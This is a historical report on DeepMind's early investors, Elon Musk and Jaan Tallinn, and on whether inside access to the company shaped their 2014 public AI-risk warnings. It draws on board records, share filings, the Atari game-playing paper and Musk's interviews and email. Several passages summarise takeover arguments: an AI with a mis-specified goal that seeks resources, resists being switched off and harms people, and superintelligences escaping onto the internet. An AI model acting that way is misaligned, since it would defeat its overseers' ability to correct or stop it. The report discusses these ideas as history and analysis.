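# DeepMind's Early Investors and the Public AI Risk Warnings of 2012–2014

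## DeepMind, its two worried investors, and five ways access could matter

DeepMind is a London artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 and Google bought in January 2014. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn both held shares in it before the sale, and both became known in those years for warning publicly that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Something they saw inside the company may have frightened them. This report calls that explanation the access claim, where access means whatever an investor or director could learn about DeepMind's work that the public could not. Their fear could also have come first and led them to invest, since someone who fears a technology has a good reason to buy into the company building it.

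### A small lab with a very large aim

The founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Few investors took that goal seriously in 2010. Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, reached the venture capitalist Peter Thiel through Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Yudkowsky was a self-taught AI theorist best known for arguing that AGI might kill everyone. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million and became the first major backers.

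All three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, and Legg wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. They believed that because they understood its dangers, they were the right people to build it. So DeepMind's founders were worried about AI from the company's first months, before it had any results.

Outsiders had little information about DeepMind. Collins (2014), in *Google buys AI start-up for US$600+ million*, called the company's website "rather spartan" and quoted its description of the business: "general-purpose learning algorithms", with first commercial uses in simulations, e-commerce and games. News reports disagreed about when it was founded, with Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014) giving 2012 and eWeek's *Google Adds Yet Another AI Acquisition in UK's DeepMind* giving 2011.

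This was normal for a private British company, which has to file accounts and name its shareholders but has no duty to publish research. DeepMind was also small. Silicon UK reported a team of at least 50, and eWeek reported 75. Most of the company's value lay in what those people knew, and if it published a method early, Google or Facebook could run it on far more computers. The best-known research it did publish before the sale was a 2013 paper on a system that learned to play Atari video games. Insiders could therefore know things that outsiders could not, though we can't tell from this alone how much there was to know.

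### The sale to Google

By late 2012 money was getting harder to find. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*, reports that Thiel stopped investing around then because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked fundraising, and he had just watched Google pay $44 million for the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students, in an auction that DeepMind had entered and quickly left. According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis had always told staff that the company would stay independent, as the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous, but the bidding for talent changed his mind.

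Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did but would not agree to their two conditions: no military use of DeepMind's technology, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI. On the day news of the acquisition broke, Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had accepted an ethics board.

Google declined to give a price, and the published figures vary. The news site Re/code, which broke the story, reported $400 million, in a passage that Payne (2014) reproduced in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*. The next day, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) collected reports ranging from $400 million to $500 million. Efrati reported more than $500 million, Mail & Guardian's *Google's $625m acquisition will help it mine 'big data'* (2014) gave $625 million,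 and City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gave £400 million. Metz and colleagues, writing nine years later, put Google's offer at $650 million. At the exchange rate of the time, £400 million was roughly $660 million, so the three highest figures are probably the same figure in two currencies. The $400 million may also be that sum with the wrong currency sign, but that is a guess.

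### Tallinn and Musk before DeepMind

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype. He sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company in 2005. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* reports that he came across one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007, wrote a program to collect the rest, and spent most of a year reading them. He then wrote to Yudkowsky, met him for four hours in a California bakery café, and gave $5,000 to the Singularity Institute, the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked.

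Tallinn's investment in DeepMind was small. Correcting the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund had skipped the first funding round (series A), joined the next two (series B and C), and ended up with about 1%. He had more access to information about the company than that stake suggests, because he was also an investor director, according to the Future of Life Institute's biography *Jaan Tallinn*. An investor director represents an investor on the board and sees board papers that ordinary shareholders do not.

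Musk was running Tesla and SpaceX and already thinking about human extinction when he met Hassabis at a conference in 2012. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Isaacson (2023) writes that Musk told Hassabis a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. AI was not on his list of threats until Hassabis suggested adding it. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind, which Isaacson describes as a way to monitor the company. No source mentions Musk having a board seat, so he probably had less access than Tallinn, and it came mainly through talking to Hassabis.

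### The argument both men took up

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, and a superintelligence is an intellect far above the human level in nearly every field. The argument connecting the two dates from 1965, before either investor was born, when the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every such task would therefore be better at designing machines, its successor would be better still, and people could lose control of the process. Yudkowsky examined what would happen if such a machine's goals were even slightly wrong. A program pursues the goal it has, even if its author meant something else, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the program off. The machine could therefore do enormous harm without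 malice. If the improvement came fast enough, people would have no second chance to correct the goal.

Tallinn met serious resistance to this early on from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. They debated it by telephone and then by email over about six weeks (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Karnofsky objected that nearly all software works like Google Maps, which plans a route and leaves the driving to a person. He expected the first AGI to work the same way, reporting its predictions and leaving people to act on them. Tallinn replied that a trivial extra program would turn a powerful predictor into something that acts, and that rival teams would be under pressure to make their systems as strong as possible, most obviously by having them improve their own code. Karnofsky's safe outcome required several things to go right together,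 and Tallinn put the chance of that at less than 10%, probably less than 1%.

They never settled it, but neither man appealed to an experiment at any laboratory. Tallinn based his "double digits" estimate of the chance of death from an AGI disaster on argument and on what he knew about how programmers work. A person could therefore become fully alarmed without seeing inside any AI company, which makes the access claim harder to establish than it first looks.

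### The order of events

| When | Tallinn | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Reads Yudkowsky's essays | |
| About 2009 | Meets Yudkowsky; first gift to the Singularity Institute | |
| Between 2010 and the sale | Fund joins DeepMind's series B and C | |
| May–June 2011 | Debates AI risk with Karnofsky | |
| 2012 | Co-founds CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk | Meets Hassabis; invests in DeepMind |
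| 2013 | | Quarrels with Larry Page about AI (Isaacson's date) |
| End of 2013 | | Tries to stop the sale to Google |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2014 | Co-founds FLI, a US non-profit on existential risk | Public warnings, June to November |
| January 2015 | | Gives FLI $10 million |

The date of Musk's quarrel with Page, then Google's chief executive, is disputed. Isaacson puts it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while Metz and colleagues put it at his 44th birthday party, in July 2015. The quarrel could have helped cause the warnings of 2014 if it happened in 2013, but not if it happened in 2015.

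### Five possible links

At least five things could connect the shares with the warnings:

1. Research results that the investor saw inside DeepMind caused the alarm.
2. DeepMind's founders persuaded the investor by argument.
3. The investor was already worried and bought shares for that reason.
4. Google's purchase of DeepMind caused the alarm, rather than anything DeepMind had built.
5. The stake changed the investor's mind very little, but it gave the warning credibility with other people.

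If research results caused the alarm, the investor should have been calm, or at most vaguely uneasy, before investing, and become worried after a demonstration or a board meeting. The warnings should be about the speed of progress and about things that already exist. They might give shorter timescales than published research supported, or appeal to what the speaker had seen and the audience had not. The best evidence would be a specific detail that was secret at the time and later proved correct. However, Page also saw DeepMind's system playing Atari games, and he wanted to buy the company. Such a result seems to frighten only people who already accept an argument for fearing it.

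Over a single lunch, the founders could persuade a prospective investor that AI might be dangerous. The investor's later warnings would be general and repeat the founders' reasoning, with little about recent progress. It is doubtful that this counts as access, since Musk held no shares when Hassabis raised the subject and Yudkowsky had been publishing the same argument online for years. Hassabis could add authority, because he was trying to build the technology and still thought it might be dangerous.

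If an investor was worried before investing, there should be letters, donations or talks from before the purchase. The investor should describe the purchase as a way to watch or influence the company, and should keep making much the same case afterwards. Tallinn's reading in 2007 is strong evidence against the idea that DeepMind started his worry, but DeepMind may still have strengthened it. Testing that would require his estimates from before and after he saw board papers. An early one appears in the emails to Karnofsky, where in June 2011 he gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades. A jump in that estimate while he was a director might reflect what he learned there, but public progress in AI over the same years could also have caused it.

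If Google's purchase of DeepMind caused Musk's alarm, the alarm should have grown from the end of 2013, when Isaacson says Musk learned of Google's plan. His language should also have been about ownership, specifically Google, Page and too much power in one company. While trying to stop the deal, he told Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Fortune (2026) still says the acquisition scared Musk into launching a rival, OpenAI. Timing cannot separate the effect of the purchase from that of the research, because DeepMind's Atari results and the sale fell within about a year of each other and Musk's public warnings came after both. The wording of his warnings is therefore the main evidence. Musk may also have helped to bring about the purchase. He described DeepMind to Page within weeks of his first talk with Hassabis, and *Book review* suggests that his boasting about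 the investment may have prompted Google to buy. If so, his investment did lead to his alarm, but through the purchase rather than through secret research.

If the shares mattered because they gave an investor credibility, we would expect him, or whoever introduces him, to mention them. This explanation makes no prediction about when his worry began. An investor frightened by the research would also mention his shares, so a line such as "I invested in DeepMind" can't show whether the shares gave him credibility or the research gave him his fear. In Effective Altruism's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat* (2018), Tallinn said that his programming career had given him a "brand", which he attached to arguments he believed and that people would otherwise have ignored. His example was the philosopher Huw Price, who began to take existential risk seriously because someone with a practical reputation in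 software did. That reputation came from Skype, and a 1% stake in a little-known London start-up may not have added much to it before Google made the start-up famous.

These links are not mutually exclusive. Musk could have heard the argument from Hassabis, bought shares to keep watch, become alarmed when Google moved in, and then found that people listened to him because he was a shareholder, even if no research result changed his mind. Tallinn could have been worried before he got involved with DeepMind and become more worried while he was involved. The most useful evidence for telling the possibilities apart would be whether each man's first recorded worry came before his first contact with DeepMind, and whether his warnings contained anything that a careful reader of public sources could not have said.

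## Company records and what DeepMind had to show before the sale

British companies must report their directors and share issues to Companies House, the government's company register, and in these years they also had to file an annual list of shareholders. DeepMind's filings are better evidence of who had access, and when, than later recollections, because they were made at the time and knowingly filing a false one is an offence.

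Companies House records also show that DeepMind dates from 2010, not 2011 or 2012 as some news reports said. The company was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited. It was probably a shelf company, which lawyers register in advance and pass on to founders who need one. It took the DeepMind name on 15 November, and Hassabis joined the board on 7 December.

### Tallinn's two years on the board

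Tallinn became a director on 23 December 2011 and left on 24 January 2014, according to Companies House. The register lists his occupation as "Investor" and his role as director, because British law has no separate office of investor director. An investor director is someone who got a board seat through an investment, and has the same legal powers and duties as any other director. A biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an AI research centre, also calls him a former director. Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind* describes him as "an early investor and an adviser", which understates his access.

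All six of DeepMind's directors left on 24 January 2014. Three new directors replaced them that day, one of whom gave Google's California headquarters as his address. The sale therefore probably closed two days before Google confirmed it on 26 January.

For most of 2011, DeepMind's board consisted of Hassabis, Luke Nosek of Thiel's firm Founders Fund, and David Gammon. In December 2011 Gammon left, and Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn joined. Bart Swanson became the sixth member in June 2013. A DeepMind spokesperson later said that the founders "always held a board majority", but they were outnumbered two to one for most of 2011 and held only three of the six seats from June 2013. The claim could still be true if the company's articles gave the founders extra votes. As one of only two or three directors who weren't founders, Tallinn would have found it hard to serve for two years without learning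 what the company was working on.

The starting date matters for the access claim because Tallinn argued with Karnofsky in May and June 2011, about six months before he joined DeepMind's board. The estimates he gave then, of the danger and of how soon AGI might arrive, were not based on the company's board papers, which he did not yet have any right to see. He may already have been talking to the founders, who moved in the same circles, so we can't assume he had no contact with them.

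Musk was never a director, and he is not among the 17 past and present officers on the register. His friend Nosek was a director from February 2011 until the sale, and Isaacson writes that the two worked together to raise money to stop Google's purchase. Musk could have asked Nosek about the company, though a director isn't free to pass company secrets to a friend.

### Was Tallinn a series A investor?

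People often call Tallinn a series A investor in DeepMind, but he says his fund joined later. The share issues listed by Companies House fit his version. DeepMind issued shares on 25 February 2011, two days after Nosek joined the board, so this was almost certainly the round that Founders Fund led. The next issue came on 28 December 2011, five days after Tallinn became a director. More shares followed on 31 January and 24 February 2012, and these look like later instalments of the same round. The listing shows no new shares between 12 March 2012 and 28 March 2013. The last issue before the sale was on 2 December 2013. If February 2011 was series A, the winter of 2011–12 was series B and 2013 was series C, then Tallinn got his board seat with his first purchase.

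The filings don't label the rounds by letter, so this matching is an inference. If it's right, the mistake may have started because Thiel and his firm put in only £1.4 million, which many investors would call seed money, making the next round series A. The annual return for 23 September 2011 falls between the two rounds and lists all shareholders, so anyone who doubts Tallinn's account can check it for his fund.

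He therefore probably bought his first shares in December 2011, after the emails to Karnofsky, and not in the company's first months.

### Musk's $5 million

The sizes of the larger stakes come from an annual return analysed in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Musk held 505,051 of the 16,406,358 shares through a trust. The percentages below are calculated from Pulse's share counts, except for Tallinn's, which is his own figure.

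| Holder | Shares | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | not given | about 1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% |

Thiel's fund owned more of DeepMind than any one founder but less than the founders' combined stake of about 31%, though the article opens by claiming that it owned more than "all three". The percentages may have been slightly different on the day of the sale, since the last annual return before it was for 23 September 2013 and the company issued more shares that December.

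Isaacson's figure of $5 million for Musk's investment closely matches the 505,051 shares on the return. At $9.90 a share, $5 million buys 505,050.5 shares, which rounds up to 505,051. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It suggests that Musk bought his whole stake in one purchase, at a fixed price in dollars, for the amount Isaacson reports.

The date of Musk's investment is less certain. Isaacson writes that Musk invested "promptly" after the 2012 meeting, but DeepMind issued no new shares for a year after 12 March 2012. Musk may have met Hassabis in the first weeks of 2012 and bought shares at the end of that winter's round. He may have bought existing shares from another holder, which would not appear as a new issue. Or he may have agreed to invest in 2012 and received his shares in the spring of 2013. At $9.90 a share, and using the later share count, the company was worth about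 $162 million. That seems high for early 2012. It fits better with the period after Thiel had decided that DeepMind was too expensive, which *Book review* says had happened by late 2012. So 2013 looks slightly more likely to me than the accounts suggest, but the evidence is thin. A company has to report the price per share when it issues new shares, so a filing that showed $9.90 would probably settle the date.

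If Musk bought his shares in 2013, he was a shareholder for less than a year, during the period when DeepMind was getting its first striking results. If he bought them in early 2012, DeepMind had much less to show when he invested.

### What a director sees and a shareholder does not

Musk's stake was about three times the size of Tallinn's, but Tallinn, as a director, had a much stronger legal right to see the company's records. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company must keep its accounting records open to its directors at all times, and the courts let directors inspect other papers they need for the job. Directors also have a duty to use reasonable care and skill, which requires staying informed.

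A start-up sends its directors papers before each board meeting, usually covering the remaining cash, the budget, hiring plans and a progress report from management. DeepMind's board papers are private, but the company had hardly any products and spent its money on researchers, so a progress report that left out research would have had little in it. A director can also ask for a demonstration and question the people who built the system. Tallinn had been a programmer for most of his life and could follow the answers.

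An ordinary shareholder gets far less. He can have the annual accounts, vote at general meetings, read the minutes of those meetings and inspect the list of other shareholders, but he has no right to board papers or research reports. Under the standard articles for private companies, holding shares does not by itself give the right to inspect the company's records. DeepMind filed its own articles in March 2011, which may have differed on this point. Shareholders with 5% of the votes can force a company to call a general meeting, but neither Musk nor Tallinn's fund had that many.

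The accounts would not have helped much. DeepMind filed the short form that the law allows small companies, and accounts don't describe research. The 2012 accounts were also ten months out of date when DeepMind filed them in October 2013.

Investors often negotiate for more information than the law requires. A shareholders' agreement can entitle an investor to monthly figures, a copy of the budget or an observer's seat at board meetings, and someone putting in $5 million could reasonably have asked for some of this. Such agreements are private, so we don't know whether Musk had one. Hassabis was also free to tell him whatever he liked, so Musk may have learned more than his legal rights guaranteed.

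Tallinn had a legal duty to keep the company's secrets while he was on the board. If his talks from 2012 and 2013 contain no confidential details, that is therefore only weak evidence that he had seen nothing worrying. The same silence from Musk would be slightly stronger evidence, unless he had signed a confidentiality agreement.

The dates show that Tallinn had access for two years and a month, but not that he used it. The register doesn't record whether he came to every meeting, read the papers, or saw a program running, let alone what he thought of it. A director who lives in Estonia and has other investments might fly in a few times a year and spend most of the meeting on the budget.

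### The program that learned to play Atari

The best-documented DeepMind work that an insider could have seen was a program that taught itself to play video games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, posted online in December 2013, about five weeks before the sale.

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from a reward, which here was the change in the game's score. The program got the screen image, the score, and the list of possible joystick moves, but no rules or description of the objects in the game. In Breakout, for example, it had to learn that the small moving square was a ball and that missing it was bad.

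The program first shrank each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked the last four together, because a single picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The stack went into a convolutional neural network, which detects small visual patterns and combines them into larger ones. For each possible move, the network produced a number, written Q(s, a), which was its estimate of the total future reward from making move *a* in situation *s* and playing as well as possible afterwards.

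The program usually made the move with the highest number. Sometimes it moved at random, because otherwise it would never have found anything better than what it was already doing. At first every move was random, and over the first million frames the share of random moves fell to one in ten.

At the start the estimates were worthless, and the program improved them by comparing each one with what happened next. After a move it had a reward *r* and a new situation *s′*, so it could calculate a better-informed target:

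target = r + γ × (the highest Q available in s′)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. Suppose the network valued a move at 3. The program made the move and scored 1 point, and the network valued the best next move at 2.5. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.5, or about 3.5, so the program adjusted the network's connections slightly to bring its estimate closer to 3.5. Over millions of such adjustments, higher values spread back from the moves that scored points to the earlier moves that had set them up.

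This method, called Q-learning, dates from 1989, but it tended to become unstable with large neural networks. One reason is that successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in order gets too much of one situation at a time. DeepMind's program kept its most recent million frames in memory and learned from random batches of 32, which mixed old and new experience. The team also reduced every reward to plus one, zero or minus one so that the same settings would work in games with very different scoring, although this meant the program could not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

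The team tested it on seven games. The table gives average scores. The "earlier programs" column shows the better of two previous learning methods, both of which relied on visual features designed by hand. The human scores are from an expert who had played each game for about two hours.

| Game | Random play | Earlier programs | DeepMind | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
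| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DeepMind's program beat two earlier methods on all seven games and the human player on three. A third earlier method, which evolved its players by selection, did better on Space Invaders when the team compared each program's highest score in a single game. The paper therefore reports beating previous approaches on six of the seven games.

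DeepMind's system succeeded in games where a good move pays off within seconds. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, its score was about 6% of the human player's. The team attributed its weak results to games that require long-term strategy, which is central to the arguments about superintelligence.

The result was still important, because the same network design and learning method worked on all seven games. The only adjustment was for Space Invaders, where the program had to sample the screen more often to detect the blinking lasers. This gave some support to DeepMind's claim to be building general-purpose learning algorithms. The trained networks were not general, though. Each game needed its own network, trained from scratch, so one that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong.

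### How much of this was secret?

DeepMind had published its Atari result by the end of 2013. The paper gave the sizes of the network and the memory and the length of training, which was enough for other researchers to rebuild the program. The program's main techniques were older. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program at IBM had learned to play at close to champion level through reinforcement learning.

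Insiders had a head start on the public. DeepMind's team ran its tests on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for AI research that Marc Bellemare and colleagues described publicly in 2012. If the work began around then, a director could have seen good results perhaps a year before the public did. Larry Page saw the system play before Google bought the company, so DeepMind did give private demonstrations. There is less evidence about what Musk saw. Isaacson's account of the meeting that led Musk to invest has him and Demis Hassabis talking in the SpaceX canteen and describes no demonstration.

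An insider could also have seen work that was not yet ready to publish. In February 2015 DeepMind reported that its program played more than half of 49 Atari games about as well as a professional games tester, or better. Some of that work may have been under way before the sale.

Access may have mattered most for judging the speed of progress. A reader of the 2013 paper saw one set of scores, while a director such as Tallinn, at meetings throughout 2012 and 2013, could have watched a program go from random play to beating a person at Pong. Seeing that could reasonably shorten someone's estimate of how long AGI would take, even if each result on its own was modest. Musk would have needed updates from Hassabis or Nosek, and the sale ended his shareholding in January 2014. When he began to warn the public about AI that June, the Atari paper had been online for six months.

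## What Musk said in public from June to November 2014

Musk mentioned the danger of AI in public at least twice before June 2014, both times lightly. The earlier mention was in an interview with The WorldPost, a partner site of The Huffington Post. Noema magazine now carries the interview as Gardels's *Innovations That Will Change Your Life*. Asked what might keep humanity from a good future, Musk talked at length about falling birth rates and then about religious extremism. He then said he hesitated to mention one other concern: "I hope the AI (artificial intelligence) is nice to us." He called himself more optimistic than the physicist Stephen Hawking or the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded CSER, and did not mention DeepMind.

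An October 2014 news report, reproduced in the blog post *Summoning The Demon* (2014), dates the remark to January. The journal New Perspectives Quarterly also published *I Hope Artificial Intelligence Is Nice to Us* (2014) under Musk's name that month. In the interview, Musk mentions that China has just lifted its one-child policy. China announced in mid-November 2013 that it would relax the policy, so the conversation probably took place within weeks of Musk's attempt to stop the sale to Google, which Isaacson puts at the end of 2013. Musk didn't mention any worry about Google, even though the interviewer had just brought up Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and automation. He may have been unable to, because the sale talks were private.

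In April 2014, Inc. magazine posted a video in which Musk and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson joke about the *Terminator* films. Emerj, an AI research and media firm, begins its catalogue of Musk's statements about AI with this video. SpaceX had named its server cluster Cyberdyne Systems, after the company in the films that builds Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity.

### CNBC, 17 June

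Musk made his first serious public comment on AI risk almost by accident, when CNBC's presenters asked him about his investment in Vicarious, a company trying to design a computer that thinks like a person. He brought up DeepMind himself. Weiss (2014) reported the exchange the next day in *Elon Musk*. Musk said he had not invested in either company for the return: "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on." He thought AI could lead to a dangerous outcome.

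The presenters were surprised and asked what the danger was. Musk said there had been films about it, such as *The Terminator*, and that the scientists in that film had not expected their invention to turn out as it did. "Nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition," he added. When they asked what anyone could do, he said he didn't know. One presenter suggested escaping to Mars, and he replied, "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly."

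Musk said he invested to watch the technology, which fits the explanation that he was already worried about it. But he said this a year or two after he invested and five months after the sale, so he may have been explaining an old decision by a newer fear. Isaacson gives the same motive, but his account adds little independent support because he was Musk's biographer and may well have got it from Musk.

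Musk said very little about the danger itself. He referred to a film and made a Monty Python joke, though this was an easy moment to mention anything frightening that DeepMind might have shown him. A confidentiality agreement would explain the lack of detail, but even under one he could have said that progress was faster than people thought, as he did in October.

DeepMind's influence is clearest in Musk's answer about Mars. In 2012 Musk had described Mars to Hassabis as a refuge from the end of civilization, and Hassabis had responded by raising AI. Two years later Musk told CNBC that Mars would be no refuge from AI. He more likely got this idea from an argument Hassabis made than from a research result, though he could also have worked it out alone.

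Stephen Hawking had already published an essay on the promise and danger of AI that spring, according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*. Hawking had no known inside view of any AI company, so a prominent person could reach the same conclusion as Musk in early 2014 from public sources and conversation.

### Two tweets in August

On 2 August Musk tweeted, "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom. We need to be super careful with AI ..." *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) shows the tweet with a time of 10:33 p.m. Copies dated 3 August probably reflect a different time zone.

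Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* also quotes a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main operating system and then hands over control. Musk meant that humanity's role might be to build its successor and then stop mattering.

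Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had written a book developing Good's and Yudkowsky's argument. He argues that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have a trivial goal, and that the first superintelligence might gain enough power to decide the future alone, so people would have to work out how to control such a machine before building it.

It is unclear how Musk came to read the book. Oxford University Press published it in Britain in early July and in the United States in September, so he recommended it before most American readers could buy it. Someone may have sent him a copy. According to CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, he had joined the centre's advisory board several months before late October. Joining could have put him in touch with people who knew Bostrom at about the right time, but this is a guess.

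The book certainly changed how Musk talked. In November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the renamed Singularity Institute, wrote in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that Musk's and Hawking's much-repeated comments were apparently "heavily informed by Superintelligence". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* also connected Musk's alarm with his recent reading. The book can only have influenced what he said from August onwards. He had already talked about dangerous outcomes in his CNBC interview, before the book was on sale, so it probably gave him better arguments for a fear he already had.

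"Increasingly probable" suggests that Musk had recently raised his estimate. He gave no reason, and reading Bostrom could have led him to do so as easily as news from DeepMind.

### Spam filters and demons in October

On 8 October, Musk was interviewed at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco by Walter Isaacson, later his biographer. He now used Bostrom's vocabulary. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reports that Musk described a machine capable of "recursive self-improvement", the process Good had described in 1965. The machine's "utility function", the measure of success it tries to maximise, turns out to be harmful to people. His example was a program built to get rid of spam email, which concludes that the best way is to get rid of humans. Emerj points out the resemblance to a thought experiment Bostrom published in 2003, in which a machine built to make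 paperclips uses up the whole Earth to make them.

Musk also made a claim at the conference that he could not have taken from the book: "I don't think anyone realizes how quickly artificial intelligence is advancing." In Emerj's transcription, he included people in Silicon Valley. He must therefore have believed he had better information than almost everyone there, but he didn't say where he got it and did not mention DeepMind. When Isaacson asked whether he read too much science fiction, Musk agreed that he probably did, according to IBTimes' *Elon Musk* (2014).

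Musk gave his most famous warning on 24 October, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. As in the CNBC exchange, he was answering a question. According to the Daily Dot's transcript, an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether it was "even close to being ready for primetime". Musk said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI. He continued, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He compared AI's developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, and said that this "doesn't work out".

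Musk also said, "I'm increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight," perhaps at the national and international level, to prevent "something very foolish". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported this as a call for an international regulatory framework, which is firmer than what Musk said. When a questioner then brought up HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Musk said HAL would be like a puppy dog compared with what he had in mind.

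Musk gave no source for any of this. Emerj speculates that the demon may have come from Daniel Suarez's thriller *Daemon*, which had come up in the replies to his August tweet. He also didn't answer the question about readiness, which had more or less asked him for a date. If his knowledge of DeepMind had convinced him that disaster was five years away, he could have said so. He may have held back because he was in front of an audience, or he may not yet have had a figure in mind. He seems to have taken the subject seriously. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself because he was still thinking about AI.

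### The email on Edge.org

About three weeks later, Musk gave a date and named DeepMind again in an exchange prompted by Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*. The piece, by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, was posted on 14 November on Edge.org, a website where the literary agent John Brockman publishes talks and essays by scientists. Brockman, citing a CNBC article from June, wrote that Lanier had arrived with news reports about Musk's and Hawking's warnings on his mind. Musk's remarks on CNBC had thus led, through Lanier, to the exchange.

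Lanier thought the fear of AI was close to a religious belief. He argued that programs that seem intelligent depend on the work of people whom nobody sees or pays. Automatic translation, for example, works by matching new text to millions of examples from human translators. Calling the program an intelligent being hides those people, and Lanier concluded that AI was probably more of a threat as a fake thing than as a real one. Brockman invited other contributors to reply in up to 500 words.

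Musk replied by email that AI progress was "incredibly fast", and that he did not mean narrow AI (programs that do one kind of task). Without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind", he wrote, people had "no idea how fast" it was, and it was growing "at a pace close to exponential". He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most", and insisted that this was not "crying wolf about something I don't understand". He wrote that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety. They believed they could control "digital superintelligences" and stop bad ones from escaping into the internet, but Musk wrote that this "remains to be seen".

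The email appeared on the site as a comment and soon disappeared. Musk almost certainly did not post it himself, though Business Insider's *ELON MUSK: Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years* says he did and that it was deleted minutes later. Nieman Reports describes Edge as a read-only site with no direct posting, so someone at Edge must have put the email up. According to Bednar, writing for the news site redOrbit, Musk's representatives told the news site Re/code that the words were genuine, but that Musk had sent them to Brockman privately and had not meant them for publication. Brockman's mistake is understandable, because he had just asked for comments and Musk had contributed to Edge before. Musk is not on the page's list of people who replied.

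The confirmation matters because some readers thought the comment was a hoax. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Musk on AGI Timeframes* guessed that a crank had written to Edge under Musk's name, partly because "10 years at most" seemed too overconfident for him. Musk's representatives also promised a longer blog post. Emerj's catalogue, which runs to 2017, lists no such post, but the catalogue is incomplete, since it also omits the Edge comment.

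Two versions of the text survive. The longer one, in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, comes from a screenshot shared by the Reddit user Buck-Nasty. It includes two remarks that bear on Musk's credibility, that he is "normally super pro technology" and that he has "never raised this issue until recent months". Langley's *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years* has the same passage, with "the issue" instead of "this issue". Business Insider and the LessWrong post give a shorter version without these remarks. SlashGear's copy also has "artificial general intelligence" where the shorter one has "artificial intelligence", but the remark about narrow AI makes the meaning much the same.

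The shorter copies share a typo, "The recognize" for "They recognize" (Business Insider changed the spelling to "recognise"), so they probably come from a single transcription. Someone may have dropped a sentence while copying, or Edge may have edited the comment while it was online. Both versions include the forecast and the mention of DeepMind.

"Until recent months" is roughly true. Musk's remark to The WorldPost was at least ten months old by then, but it was a single hesitant sentence at the end of an interview about trains and birth rates. His regular warnings had started in June. The phrase refers only to when he began speaking about the risk, and he could have been worried for years before that.

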